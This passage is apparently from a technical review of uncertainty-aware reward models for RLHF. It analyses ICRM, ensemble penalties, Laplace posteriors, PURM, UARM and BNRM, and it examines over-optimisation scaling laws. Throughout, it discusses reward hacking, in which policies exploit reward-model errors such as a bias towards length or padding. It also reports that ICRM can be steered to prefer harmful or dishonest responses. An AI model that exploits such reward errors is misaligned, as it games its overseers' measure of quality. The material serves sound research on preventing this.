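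At their preferred setting of $\gamma=0.1$ with eight examples, $\tau^\star$ is 82 and $\mu^\star$ is 0.988. They present the result as a guarantee against over-optimisation because the training margin stays finite, at about 4.4 in this case. The result does not guarantee a sensible score for a response unlike the training data.

By the theorem, the concentration $\tau$ depends only on $\gamma$ and the number of examples. The same calculation works for a group of similar pairs on which people disagree. If a share $f$ of the votes goes to the first response, the best distribution is Beta$(1+f/\gamma_N,\,1+(1-f)/\gamma_N)$. The mean moves with $f$, but $\tau$ is again 82, whether the vote is unanimous or evenly split. Eight examples that contradict each other, or have nothing to do with the question, have the same target $\tau$ as eight clear ones. So $\tau$ is closest to a count of the labels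 in the prompt. The training schedule sets its value regardless of the information in the labels, so it doesn't measure disagreement among people or the model's ignorance of a subject.

The mean is the useful part, and it responds to the examples. On RM-Bench, the accuracy of an ICRM based on Qwen3-4B rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2% with no examples, so for standard preferences the examples do little more than bring ICRM up to the same level. Unlike a fixed reward model, ICRM can adapt to different preferences, including harmful ones. When the examples favoured the more harmful or less honest response, ICRM followed them with up to 89% accuracy.

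Hong and colleagues also tested whether ICRM follows a mixture of preferences. They reversed the preference in a share of the examples and measured the share of new pairs on which the model chose the reversed answer. The average gap between the two shares, which they call a calibration error, fell from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64. In an ablation with 32 examples on a safety dataset, the error was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained with examples in its prompt, 0.25 for ICRM without the KL penalty and 0.10 for the full version.

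This measure counts choices and ignores the stated probabilities. If 30% of the examples are reversed, a model that always gives the reversed answer a probability of 0.3 will never choose it, so its error is 0.3. Over the eleven shares of reversed examples they tested, from 0 to 1, such a model would have an average error of 0.18, worse than ICRM's, although its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated.

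Reinforcement learning requires a score for a single response, so Hong and colleagues multiply the response's utility by its confidence, $u\log(1+e^{c})$. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with this reward, using eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The trained model scored 53.8% on MATH500, compared with 51.4% when trained with a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4% when the reward came from a program that checks the final answer.

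They describe the product of utility and confidence factor as a heuristic, and it has a new form of the zero-point problem that single rewards have. Suppose two responses have utilities of 1 and 2 and confidence factors of 3 and 1. The scores are 3 and 2, so the first response wins. Subtracting 3 from both utilities changes none of the predicted preferences, but the scores become −6 and −1, so the second response wins.

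## Using uncertainty when a policy is optimised

Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so uncertainty-aware methods combine the reward with its uncertainty. Hong and colleagues multiply utility by confidence, while most other methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty. The argument for a penalty is that optimisation selects responses whose rewards are overestimated, and overestimates are more common where the reward model is uncertain, so lowering uncertain rewards leads to better choices. Each step of this argument depends on conditions that may not hold.

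### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose the true rewards of the responses to a prompt follow a standard normal distribution, and each score is the true reward plus independent normal noise with a variance of 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. This is because choosing the highest score favours responses with positive noise as well as those with high true rewards. Economists call this overestimation the winner's curse.

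The overestimate grows with more sampling. The best of 1,000 has an average score of 4.58 and a true reward of 2.29. Even so, this isn't over-optimisation, since the true reward is still rising. Gao and colleagues give the general formula for a normally distributed true reward $R$ and a score $s$ with independent normal noise $Z$ that averages zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[R]+\big(s-\mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} .$$

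The fraction pulls the score back towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the noise has the same variance for every response, shrinkage never changes the order of the responses, so we can choose the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward eventually fell in their experiments, and concluded that the cause was either a different kind of noise or something other than noise.

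Shrinkage can change the order of scores when their noise variances differ. With a standard normal prior, a score of 3 with a noise variance of 3 shrinks to $3/(1+3)=0.75$, while a score of 2 with a noise variance of 0.5 shrinks to $2/(1+0.5)=1.33$, so the lower score gives the higher estimate of true reward. If both had a noise variance of 3, they would shrink to 0.75 and 0.50 and stay in the same order.

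Unequal noise can also make the true reward fall. Suppose 99% of responses have a noise variance of 0.25 and the other 1% have a noise variance of 24, while true rewards are standard normal in both groups:

| Score | Share of very noisy responses at this score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.69 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.32 |

Harder optimisation leads to higher scores, and above 3 an increasing share of those scores comes from the very noisy group. A chooser who knew each response's group could avoid this, because a very noisy response with a score of 5 has an expected reward of 0.2, while a precise one with a score of 1 has an expected reward of 0.8.

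### When the posterior mean is enough

The shrunken score is a posterior mean. A risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average true reward, needs nothing else. Aouad and colleagues prove this as a step in deriving their scaling law. Let $\hat r(y)=\mathbb{E}[R_y\mid D]$ be the posterior mean for response $y$ given the preference data $D$. For any policy that can see the data but not the true rewards,

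$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_y]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbb{E}[R_y\mid D]\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(y)] .$$

There is no winner's curse when $\hat r$ is the posterior mean. The average true reward equals the average score however hard the policy optimises $\hat r$, because the posterior mean already reflects everything the policy could use to make its choice. This also holds for the usual RLHF objective with its KL penalty, because that objective is linear in the reward. A response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 is therefore worth exactly as much as one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

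A further penalty therefore needs a separate justification. One is risk aversion, since a dangerous answer may do more harm than an excellent answer does good. Another is that the score isn't a correct posterior mean. The proof assumes the right prior and noise model, but a large network trained mainly to fit the recorded choices may shrink its scores far too little.

The Bayesian linear head already includes some shrinkage. In the Welsh example, the feature's most probable weight was 0 because the training data contained no Welsh, so the feature added nothing to the reward. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty would lower the reward for Welsh text, even though there was no overestimate to correct. Shrinkage also requires a value to shrink towards, and preference data don't determine the zero point of the rewards for each prompt. A natural choice is the average reward of the starting model's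 responses to that prompt.

### Rules for penalising uncertainty

Let an ensemble give a response the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$. Three common rules are:

$$\text{worst case: } \min_k r_k,\qquad \text{mean minus variance: } \bar r-\lambda s^2,\qquad \text{lower confidence bound: } \bar r-c\,s .$$

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the worst case and the mean minus variance. Yang and colleagues used the mean minus variance and the lower confidence bound with their Laplace approximation.

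Suppose five models give response A the rewards 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and response B the rewards 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 1. The variance is 2.56 for A and 0.20 for B.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.20 | 1.50 | A |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.94 | 1.48 | A |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.92 | 1.40 | B |
| Lower confidence bound, $c=1$ | 0.60 | 1.05 | B |
| Worst case | −1.00 | 1.00 | B |

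The cautious rules choose B, which is the better answer if the dissenting model's low score for A reflects a real flaw, but the worse one if that score is wrong.

The variance rule also depends on the scale of the rewards. With $\lambda=0.2$, A scores 1.69 and B scores 1.46. Doubling every reward reverses the order, with B at 2.84 and A at 2.35, because the variance quadruples. Under the lower confidence bound, doubling the rewards would not change the order. All three rules need centred rewards, since otherwise the members' arbitrary offsets count as disagreement.

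Penalties can act like shrinkage for high scores. In the earlier example, a score of 3 with a noise variance of 3 ranks below a score of 2 with a noise variance of 0.5 if $\lambda$ is above 0.4 or $c$ is above 0.98. But for low scores, the two move in opposite directions. Shrinkage raises a score of −2 with a noise variance of 3 to −0.5, while a penalty lowers it further. This rarely matters in best-of-$n$ because low-scoring responses are unlikely to be chosen anyway. In reinforcement learning, the penalty makes the policy avoid a low-scoring response with high uncertainty more strongly than the evidence justifies.

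### One formula for the mean, worst-case and variance rules

In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the plain mean, the worst case and the mean minus variance from a single formula. Their account leaves out the lower confidence bound. They imagine an adversary who replaces the believed distribution of reward, $p$, with a worse one, $Q$. The adversary pays a price $b$ for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The lowest reward the adversary can achieve, price included, is the response's effective reward:

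$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-b\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big] .$$

The adversary's best choice of $Q$ is proportional to $p(r)e^{-r/b}$, which moves probability towards low rewards. If the price is very high, $Q$ stays at $p$ and the effective reward is the mean. As the price approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest possible reward, which gives the worst-case rule. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly

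$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2b},$$

so the mean-minus-variance rule is correct for a normal distribution, with $\lambda=1/(2b)$.

For other distributions, the variance formula is an approximation, and it can be poor when $b$ is small. With $b=0.2$, the exact effective reward of response A is −0.68, but the variance formula gives −4.2, far below the lowest of the five models' rewards. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in an example with ten models, but still recommend the variance formula as a default for small ensembles. With five models, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and the further terms of the exact formula are even harder to estimate.

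They also propose setting $b$ equal to $\beta$, the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, so that $\lambda$ would not need tuning. The derivation doesn't require this, and they acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and that they equate them for simplicity. The resulting penalties can be very large. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with $\beta=0.01$, for which the formula gives $\lambda=50$, while $\lambda=0.5$ worked best in their best-of-$n$ tests.

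The mathematics alone does not justify penalising uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward of uncertain responses. It comes from treating the policy as a Bayesian posterior in which a response's chance of being "optimal" is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging the standard objective over the posterior over rewards gives the mean reward, with neither a penalty nor a bonus for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues explain what each rule assumes but report no experiments to show which one works.

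### How over-optimisation scales

Measuring over-optimisation takes many quality judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which served as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

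$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants that can differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve rises, peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\gamma)$ and then falls. They chose this form from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data raised the gold reward, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not improve the gold reward at a given KL distance from the initial policy, so it acted much like early stopping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods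 like DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They prove that if true rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy within a KL budget $K$ can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

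where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The highest gold reward in their best-of-$n$ tests grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, plus a constant, and this form explained 95 to 99% of the variation. More data therefore helps slowly. With $p=1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data-limited bound by only 24%. This makes it attractive to look for gains from the reward model's uncertainty, which needs no new labels.

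### Ensembles and Laplace adapters

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of test with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds for initialising the head and ordering the examples. In half of the set-ups they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

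In best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 samples, all three methods (the plain mean, the worst case and the mean minus variance) beat the average single reward model. The gains reached about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst case and the mean minus variance showed no over-optimisation, while the plain mean over-optimised when labels were noisy. Since all three had gains of a similar size, much of the benefit must come from averaging and not from the penalty. This fits the shrinkage argument, because averaging cancels part of the noise.

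In PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and the policy then performed considerably worse. Together with Gao and colleagues' result, this suggests that a KL penalty alone is a crude way to prevent over-optimisation, but that a weak one is useful alongside an ensemble.

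*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles take substantial computing resources to run during training, even when the members are only adapters. The Laplace approximation of Yang and colleagues needs only one trained model. They illustrate over-optimisation with a policy asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. After extreme over-optimisation, the policy repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality until the response ended. The proxy reward model scored this text 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9.

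Their experiment used best-of-$n$ with 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold reward of responses selected by the unpenalised proxy started to fall at large $n$. Both the standard-deviation and the variance penalty gave better results, and the variance penalty may have been slightly better of the two. The penalties grew as $n$ increased, as we would expect if harder optimisation selects more uncertain responses. An ensemble clearly outperformed the single model, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble helped further.

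This is direct evidence that a posterior over the weights can improve selection. But Yang and colleagues compared a range of penalty strengths using the gold model, which a developer working with real people doesn't have. They also claim in their conclusion to achieve the highest gold reward in RLHF, but their results section covers only best-of-$n$.

### PURM in reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues tested PURM in PPO with a policy based on Qwen2.5-3B. They subtracted $\lambda u$ from each mean reward, where $u$ is the response's average overlap with up to 10,000 earlier samples. They trained the reward models being compared on half of the preference data, and used the other half to train a validation model that simulated true quality when judging the policy's responses.

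With the standard Bradley-Terry reward, the validation reward began to fall at around 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five delayed this slightly, while PURM delayed it to around 3,000 steps and produced the highest peak reward. When asked how to get clothes for free, the policy trained with the Bradley-Terry reward lectured on the ethics of taking things without permission, while the one trained with PURM suggested thrift shops and online communities.

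Most of PURM's improvement came from the penalty. With $\lambda=0$, PURM was only slightly better than the standard model, while $\lambda=100$ prevented the policy from learning a stable strategy. But it isn't clear that the penalty works by discouraging responses whose rewards are uncertain, because extreme rewards have a low overlap. In the earlier example, a penalty of $10u$ would subtract about 10 points from the ordinary response and only 2.4 from the extreme one. The overlaps in the runs were much smaller, at roughly 0.04 to 0.14, but the direction of the effect is the same.

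Sun and colleagues also report that the uncertainty rose and then fell during training, whereas a measure that warned of over-optimisation should rise late, when the policy starts to exploit the reward model. The validation model can also miss over-optimisation, because it learned from the same kind of preference data as the reward models. If both halves of the data favour long answers, it will give high scores to a policy that exploits this bias.

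### Shrinking advantages in UARM

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* applies shrinkage directly. Its method, UARM, trains the reward model on numerical ratings instead of pairwise choices. The model predicts several quantiles of each response's rating and uses the median as the reward. Conformal prediction then turns the quantiles into an interval. It sets aside 20% of the training data and finds how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles the interval must span to contain the actual rating in, say, 90% of those cases.

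UARM is designed for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward $m$ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training promotes or discourages the response. UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance $v_i$ and subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards, which leaves an estimate $g^2$ of the variance in true quality. The new advantage is

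$$\tilde A_i=\frac{g^2}{g^2+v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-m}{g} .$$

The first fraction is the shrinkage factor from Gao and colleagues' formula, with a separate noise variance for each response. A wide interval therefore moves both positive and negative advantages towards zero, whereas a penalty always lowers them.

The paper gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8 and a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20. Since the group mean is 9, ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one 1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for the other three, UARM would help by reducing the padded answer's advantage to about 0.38. But the good answer's advantage would fall slightly, to −0.20, because the unreliable score of 20 still counts fully in the mean. Weighting the mean by reliability as well would reduce this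 problem.

UARM also seems to convert interval width to noise incorrectly. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but UARM divides the full width by 1.645. The result is twice the standard deviation, which makes the noise variance four times too large. If the average noise exceeds the group's variance, the estimate of $g^2$ drops to almost zero and the group has almost no effect on the policy.

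On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, UARM's predictions explained 54.3% of the variance in HelpSteer ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 79.4% and 77.0%. According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper tests only the reward model. It reports no policy training and leaves a broader evaluation of this claim to future work. The guarantee on the intervals also holds only for responses like those in the held-out data, so it weakens as optimisation moves the policy away from them, which is when it is most needed.

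### Reward models that are wrong together

The main objection to penalties is that a reward model, or a whole ensemble, can be wrong without being uncertain. Write the error of ensemble member $k$ as $e+\varepsilon_k$, where $e$ is common to all members and $\varepsilon_k$ is its own. If these parts are independent, with variances $V$ and $v$, then

$$\text{error variance of the mean}=V+\frac{v}{K},\qquad \text{expected variance between members}=v .$$

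With $V=1$, $v=0.2$ and five members, the mean has an error variance of 1.04, but the members' spread gives an estimate of only about 0.2. Adding members can't reduce the error variance below 1. If all the members share the noise in the example where 1% of responses were very noisy, their spread is no larger for those responses than for the others. The penalty is then the same for both, and the true reward falls just as before.

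Shared errors are likely in practice. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers, every model trained on their choices will learn to reward length, and all of them will give a padded answer a high score. Most ensembles also share a pretrained backbone and the errors that come from it. The members in Coste and colleagues' experiment shared both their data and their backbone, which makes their good results somewhat surprising. One explanation is that small proxy models and noisy labels produced many errors specific to one member, which an ensemble can detect. The experiment also treats the gold model as the truth, so any mismatch between the gold model and human preferences doesn't count as an error.

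Eisenstein and colleagues tried to reduce the errors that ensemble members share by using reward models from separate pretraining runs. These ensembles generalised better than ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both kinds outperformed single models. Varying the pretraining seed therefore exposes some errors that a common backbone hides. However, reward hacking continued because the policies exploited errors that all the members still shared. The members were trained on the same preference data, and changing the pretraining seed does not correct bias in the labels. Pretraining several language models is also too expensive for most developers.

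Training each ensemble member on a different random part of the data would make the members more diverse, but Coste and colleagues decided against it because models trained on less data are less accurate. It also wouldn't remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset. A Laplace posterior doesn't depend on disagreement between models, so it can flag an unfamiliar response even when the members of an ensemble would agree on it. But if thousands of comparisons favour longer answers, the posterior will be narrow in that direction and the penalty for a long answer will be small.

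An uncertainty penalty can help without catching every error, provided that overestimates are somewhat more common among uncertain responses. The best-of-$n$ results suggest that this is often true, which is a reasonable case for a modest penalty combined with a limit on how far the policy may drift. The models' agreement doesn't justify optimising harder, because they can share errors. To find those errors, developers need new human judgements of the responses that the policy produces, including high-scoring ones with low uncertainty. Labelling only uncertain pairs would miss them.

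## Rewards built from non-negative factors

An uncertainty penalty cannot correct an error that all the reward models share, such as a bias towards longer answers. Duan and colleagues instead try to change the reward itself with their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM), which builds the reward from factors that can add to the score but never subtract from it. The model is meant to give factors like length a weight near zero. The idea comes from methods for finding topics in documents.

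### Parts that only add

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Lee and Seung (1999) applied this method to a database of faces and the text of an encyclopedia in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. For text, one smaller table lists how often each word occurs in each topic, and the other lists how much of each topic each document contains.

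Suppose a document has 10 units of a housing topic and 5 units of a cooking topic:

| Word | Housing, per unit | Cooking, per unit | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| rent | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| deposit | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| oven | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| flour | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |

Both topics contribute to the count for "oven", and neither can reduce the other's contribution. Principal component analysis allows negative numbers, so a large amount of one component can cancel part of another. In a follow-up paper, *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000), Lee and Seung say that this cancellation produces a very distributed representation, while non-negative factors can represent parts.

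Mingyuan Zhou and three co-authors published a probabilistic version, Poisson factor analysis, in 2012. The expected counts are the same weighted sums, and the actual counts vary around them with a Poisson distribution. In the notation of Duan and colleagues, a document's word counts $n$ follow

$$n\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(\Phi\theta),\qquad \theta_k\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha,1),$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the topics and $\theta$ holds the document's topic amounts. ($\Phi$ no longer stands for the normal distribution function here.) The gamma distribution covers the positive numbers. With a shape $\alpha$ of 0.1, about 66% of draws are below 0.01, so most documents contain only a few topics in any noticeable amount. Zhou (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Negative Binomial Factor Analysis*, points out a weakness of the Poisson part, which misses the tendency of a word that has appeared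 once to appear again. BNRM avoids this problem because its data are choices instead of word counts.

Zhou is also an author of BNRM and of its predecessor, the Bayesian non-negative decision layer. Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer*, replaced the last layer of image classifiers with non-negative factors. The network computes a distribution over the factors present in an image, and a table of non-negative weights links the factors to the classes. BNRM keeps this design but uses a single column of weights, because a reward model has one output.

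### The generative model

BNRM describes each response by a vector of local activations, $\theta$, with one non-negative entry per factor. A vector of global weights, $\Phi$, applies to all responses. The model is

$$\Phi_k\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(\gamma_0,\delta_0),\qquad \theta_k\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha_0,\beta_0),$$

$$r(x,y)=\theta^\top\Phi=\sum_k\theta_k\Phi_k,\qquad P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

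The last formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Here is an example with three factors and two responses, A and B:

| Factor | Weight $\Phi_k$ | Activation in A | Activation in B | Added to A | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Clear layout | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Length | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reward | | | | 2.1 | 1.3 |

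The margin is 0.8, so the probability of preferring A is $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$. If the weight on length were zero, the margin would be 1 and the probability 0.73. Duan and colleagues expect a sparse $\theta$ to describe each response with a few factors, and a sparse $\Phi$ to turn off factors that mislead the model across the whole dataset.

The factor names in this table are invented. BNRM learns its factors from the choices alone, without labels. Each comparison provides only one choice from which to learn about two vectors of activations, whereas a document provides a count for every word in the vocabulary.

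A response that activates no factors has a reward of 0, the lowest possible value. Rewards are still not comparable across prompts, because a factor that is equally active in every response to a prompt cancels out of the margins.

### Weibull posteriors

The exact posterior over $\theta$ and $\Phi$ is intractable, so BNRM uses variational inference. The approximating family consists of Weibull distributions, which also cover the positive numbers. Hu and colleagues chose them because they resemble gamma distributions but are easier to sample in a way that lets gradients through. For a shape $a$ and a scale $b$, a draw is

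$$\theta_k=b\,\big(-\ln(1-u)\big)^{1/a},\qquad u\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1),$$

and the mean is $b\,\Gamma(1+1/a)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. With a shape of 2 and a mean of 1, the scale is $1/0.886=1.128$. A uniform draw of 0.5 then gives $1.128\times\sqrt{0.693}=0.94$, while draws of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.37 and 1.71. All the randomness comes from $u$, so the gradient of the loss reaches both $a$ and $b$, as in PURM's reparameterisation trick.

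The backbone's feature vector $z$ goes through two small layers, one for the shapes and one for the scales. A softplus function, $\log(1+e^t)$, keeps the shapes positive. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, produces the scales. The global weights have their own learned shapes and scales, which do not depend on the text.

These distributions make the preference less certain. If each activation and weight in the three-factor example is the mean of an independent Weibull distribution with shape 2, the margin has a variance of about 2.3. MacKay's approximation then lowers the preference probability from 0.69 to 0.64.

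### The training loop and its cost

BNRM has 1,024 factors. For each comparison, training goes through these steps:

1. The backbone computes a feature vector for the chosen response and another for the rejected one.
2. The two small layers turn each vector into 1,024 shapes and 1,024 scales.
3. Random draws give the activations $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ and one set of weights $\Phi$ for both responses.
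4. The loss combines the Bradley-Terry log-loss with the KL divergences from the priors.
5. A gradient step updates the small layers, the shapes and scales of $\Phi$, and the trainable part of the backbone.

For one pair and one set of draws, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big((\theta^+-\theta^-)^\top\Phi\big)+\eta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}_{\theta^+}+\mathrm{KL}_{\theta^-}+\mathrm{KL}_{\Phi}\big],$$

where each KL term measures how far the approximate posterior lies from its prior. On average over the draws, this is the negative of an ELBO with weight $\eta$ on the divergences. Duan and colleagues set $\eta=10^{-5}$.

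BNRM adds little computation because the backbone accounts for most of the total. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 1.3% longer with BNRM. Scoring a response needs only one pass through the backbone, after which drawing more samples of $\theta$ and $\Phi$ takes little compute. For the smaller Gemma models, LoRA adapters were trained along with the new head. The main text describes full fine-tuning for the 8-billion-parameter model, but according to the appendix, only the value head was updated.

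The printed algorithm also differs from the formulas in two places. First, it divides the scale by the exponential of a gamma function, although dividing by the gamma function itself would give the intended mean. The network can largely compensate by learning a larger output. Second, it writes the KL divergence from prior to posterior, the reverse of the direction in the ELBO. The two directions give very different values near zero. For a scale of 0.01, a shape of 2 and a Gamma(1, 1) prior, the divergence is about 4 in the ELBO's direction and about 20,000 in the other. Hu and colleagues give a closed formula for the ELBO's direction, so the reversal is probably a misprint. If the code did use the reversed direction, it would be very hard for factors to approach zero.

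### What makes the factors sparse

Duan and colleagues credit the gamma priors with making BNRM sparse, but whether a gamma prior favors sparsity depends on its shape parameter. Their equations don't specify the priors' constants. Hu and colleagues used Gamma(1, 1) for the weights and, in the simple version of their model, for the activations. Gamma(1, 1) is the exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Only 1% of its draws are below 0.01, compared with 66% for a shape of 0.1.

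In the ELBO, this prior even pushes factors away from zero. For a Weibull distribution with mean $m$ and shape $a$, the formula of Hu and colleagues simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL}=m-\log m+h(a),$$

where $h(a)$ depends only on the shape. The divergence is smallest at a mean of 1. With a shape of 2, it is 0.28 at a mean of 1, 1.7 at a mean of 0.1 and 6.2 at a mean of 0.001. At a mean of exactly zero it is infinite, so the code must keep the scales slightly above zero to compute it at all. A prior with a smaller shape would pull the mean closer to zero, but the divergence at exactly zero would still be infinite.

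The exact zeros come from the ReLU. When its input is negative, the scale is zero and so is every draw, whatever the prior. For the global weights, the ReLU as printed also stops learning, because a negative input has zero gradient and the weight stays at zero. If the starting inputs were spread evenly around zero and the code had no lower limit, half the factors would have zero weight before training began.

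An experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this explanation. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, 97% of the last layer's weights were non-zero in an ordinary network, 23% in a network with non-negative features and weights but no distributions, and 12% in one with the full Bayesian layer. Non-negativity therefore accounts for most of the sparsity. Some of the remaining difference may come from an optional threshold subtracted from the weights before the ReLU.

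### How weakly the prior pulls

With $\eta=10^{-5}$, the prior has little influence on an active factor. Suppose a factor has a mean activation of 2 and a global weight of 0.03, about the size of the three weights that Duan and colleagues list in their examples. For a pair with a margin of 1, the log-loss gradient with respect to this activation has a magnitude of about 0.008. The prior's gradient is 0.000005, about 1,600 times smaller.

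In an exact ELBO, the divergence for $\theta$ would have a weight of 1, because each response has its own $\theta$. The divergence for $\Phi$ would have a weight of $1/N$ in each comparison, because all $N$ comparisons share $\Phi$. With the 40,000 comparisons in the smaller training set, that is $2.5\times10^{-5}$. BNRM uses $10^{-5}$ for both, which is close to the right weight for $\Phi$ but 100,000 times too small for $\theta$.

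The sensitivity test of Duan and colleagues also suggests that the prior contributes little to accuracy. They trained BNRM on Gemma-2B with different values of $\eta$ and found that $10^{-5}$ gave the best average over four datasets. They call $10^{-6}$ the weakest setting, but it scored 72.7% on RewardBench, compared with 72.5% for the standard setting and 64.5% for the Bradley-Terry baseline. They take this as evidence that BNRM needs little tuning. Making the prior ten times weaker also did not reduce the gain on this benchmark.

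### Which part of BNRM does the work

BNRM differs from a standard reward model in more than its distributions. If we replace every draw with its mean, the reward becomes

$$\bar r=\sum_k \bar\Phi_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_k^\top z+c_k),\qquad \bar\Phi_k\ge0,$$

where $v_k$ and $c_k$ are the learned parameters of the layer that produces the scales. This is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer and non-negative output weights. On Gemma-2B, the standard linear head has 2,048 weights, while BNRM's two small layers have about 4.2 million. Some of the improvement could come from the hidden layer alone.

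Duan and colleagues do not include a useful control, a deterministic non-negative head with the same hidden layer and constraints but no random draws or priors. Their baselines are several versions of Bradley-Terry, including an ensemble of three, as well as GRM and InfoRM. GRM trains the language model's output layer together with the reward head, and InfoRM is designed to filter irrelevant information out of the features. Comparisons with these baselines cannot isolate how much of the gain comes from the Bayesian part.

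Hu and colleagues did run such a control for their image classifier:

| Last layer | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
| Non-negative, without distributions | 76.7% |
| Bayesian non-negative | 79.8% |

About two fifths of the improvement came from non-negativity alone. The rest seems to have come from the distributions, perhaps because random draws during training discourage overfitting, much as dropout does. This is good evidence that the Bayesian part can help, but the result may not carry over to reward models, which learn from pairwise choices and usually start from a pretrained language model.

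Duan and colleagues' table of settings also lists a learning rate for BNRM that is five times that of the baselines for LoRA training and ten times for full fine-tuning, although they say that all training settings except $\eta$ follow those of GRM. The higher learning rate could improve or worsen the results, and testing the baselines at the same rate would show which.

BNRM's distributions don't appear to be used after training. In the PPO experiments, the reward model gives the policy a score, and the description includes no variance or uncertainty penalty. The best-of-$n$ test also picks the response with the highest score. Using only the mean is reasonable if it is a good posterior mean. But these experiments test only the score, so they can't show whether BNRM's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

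### What the two variances measure

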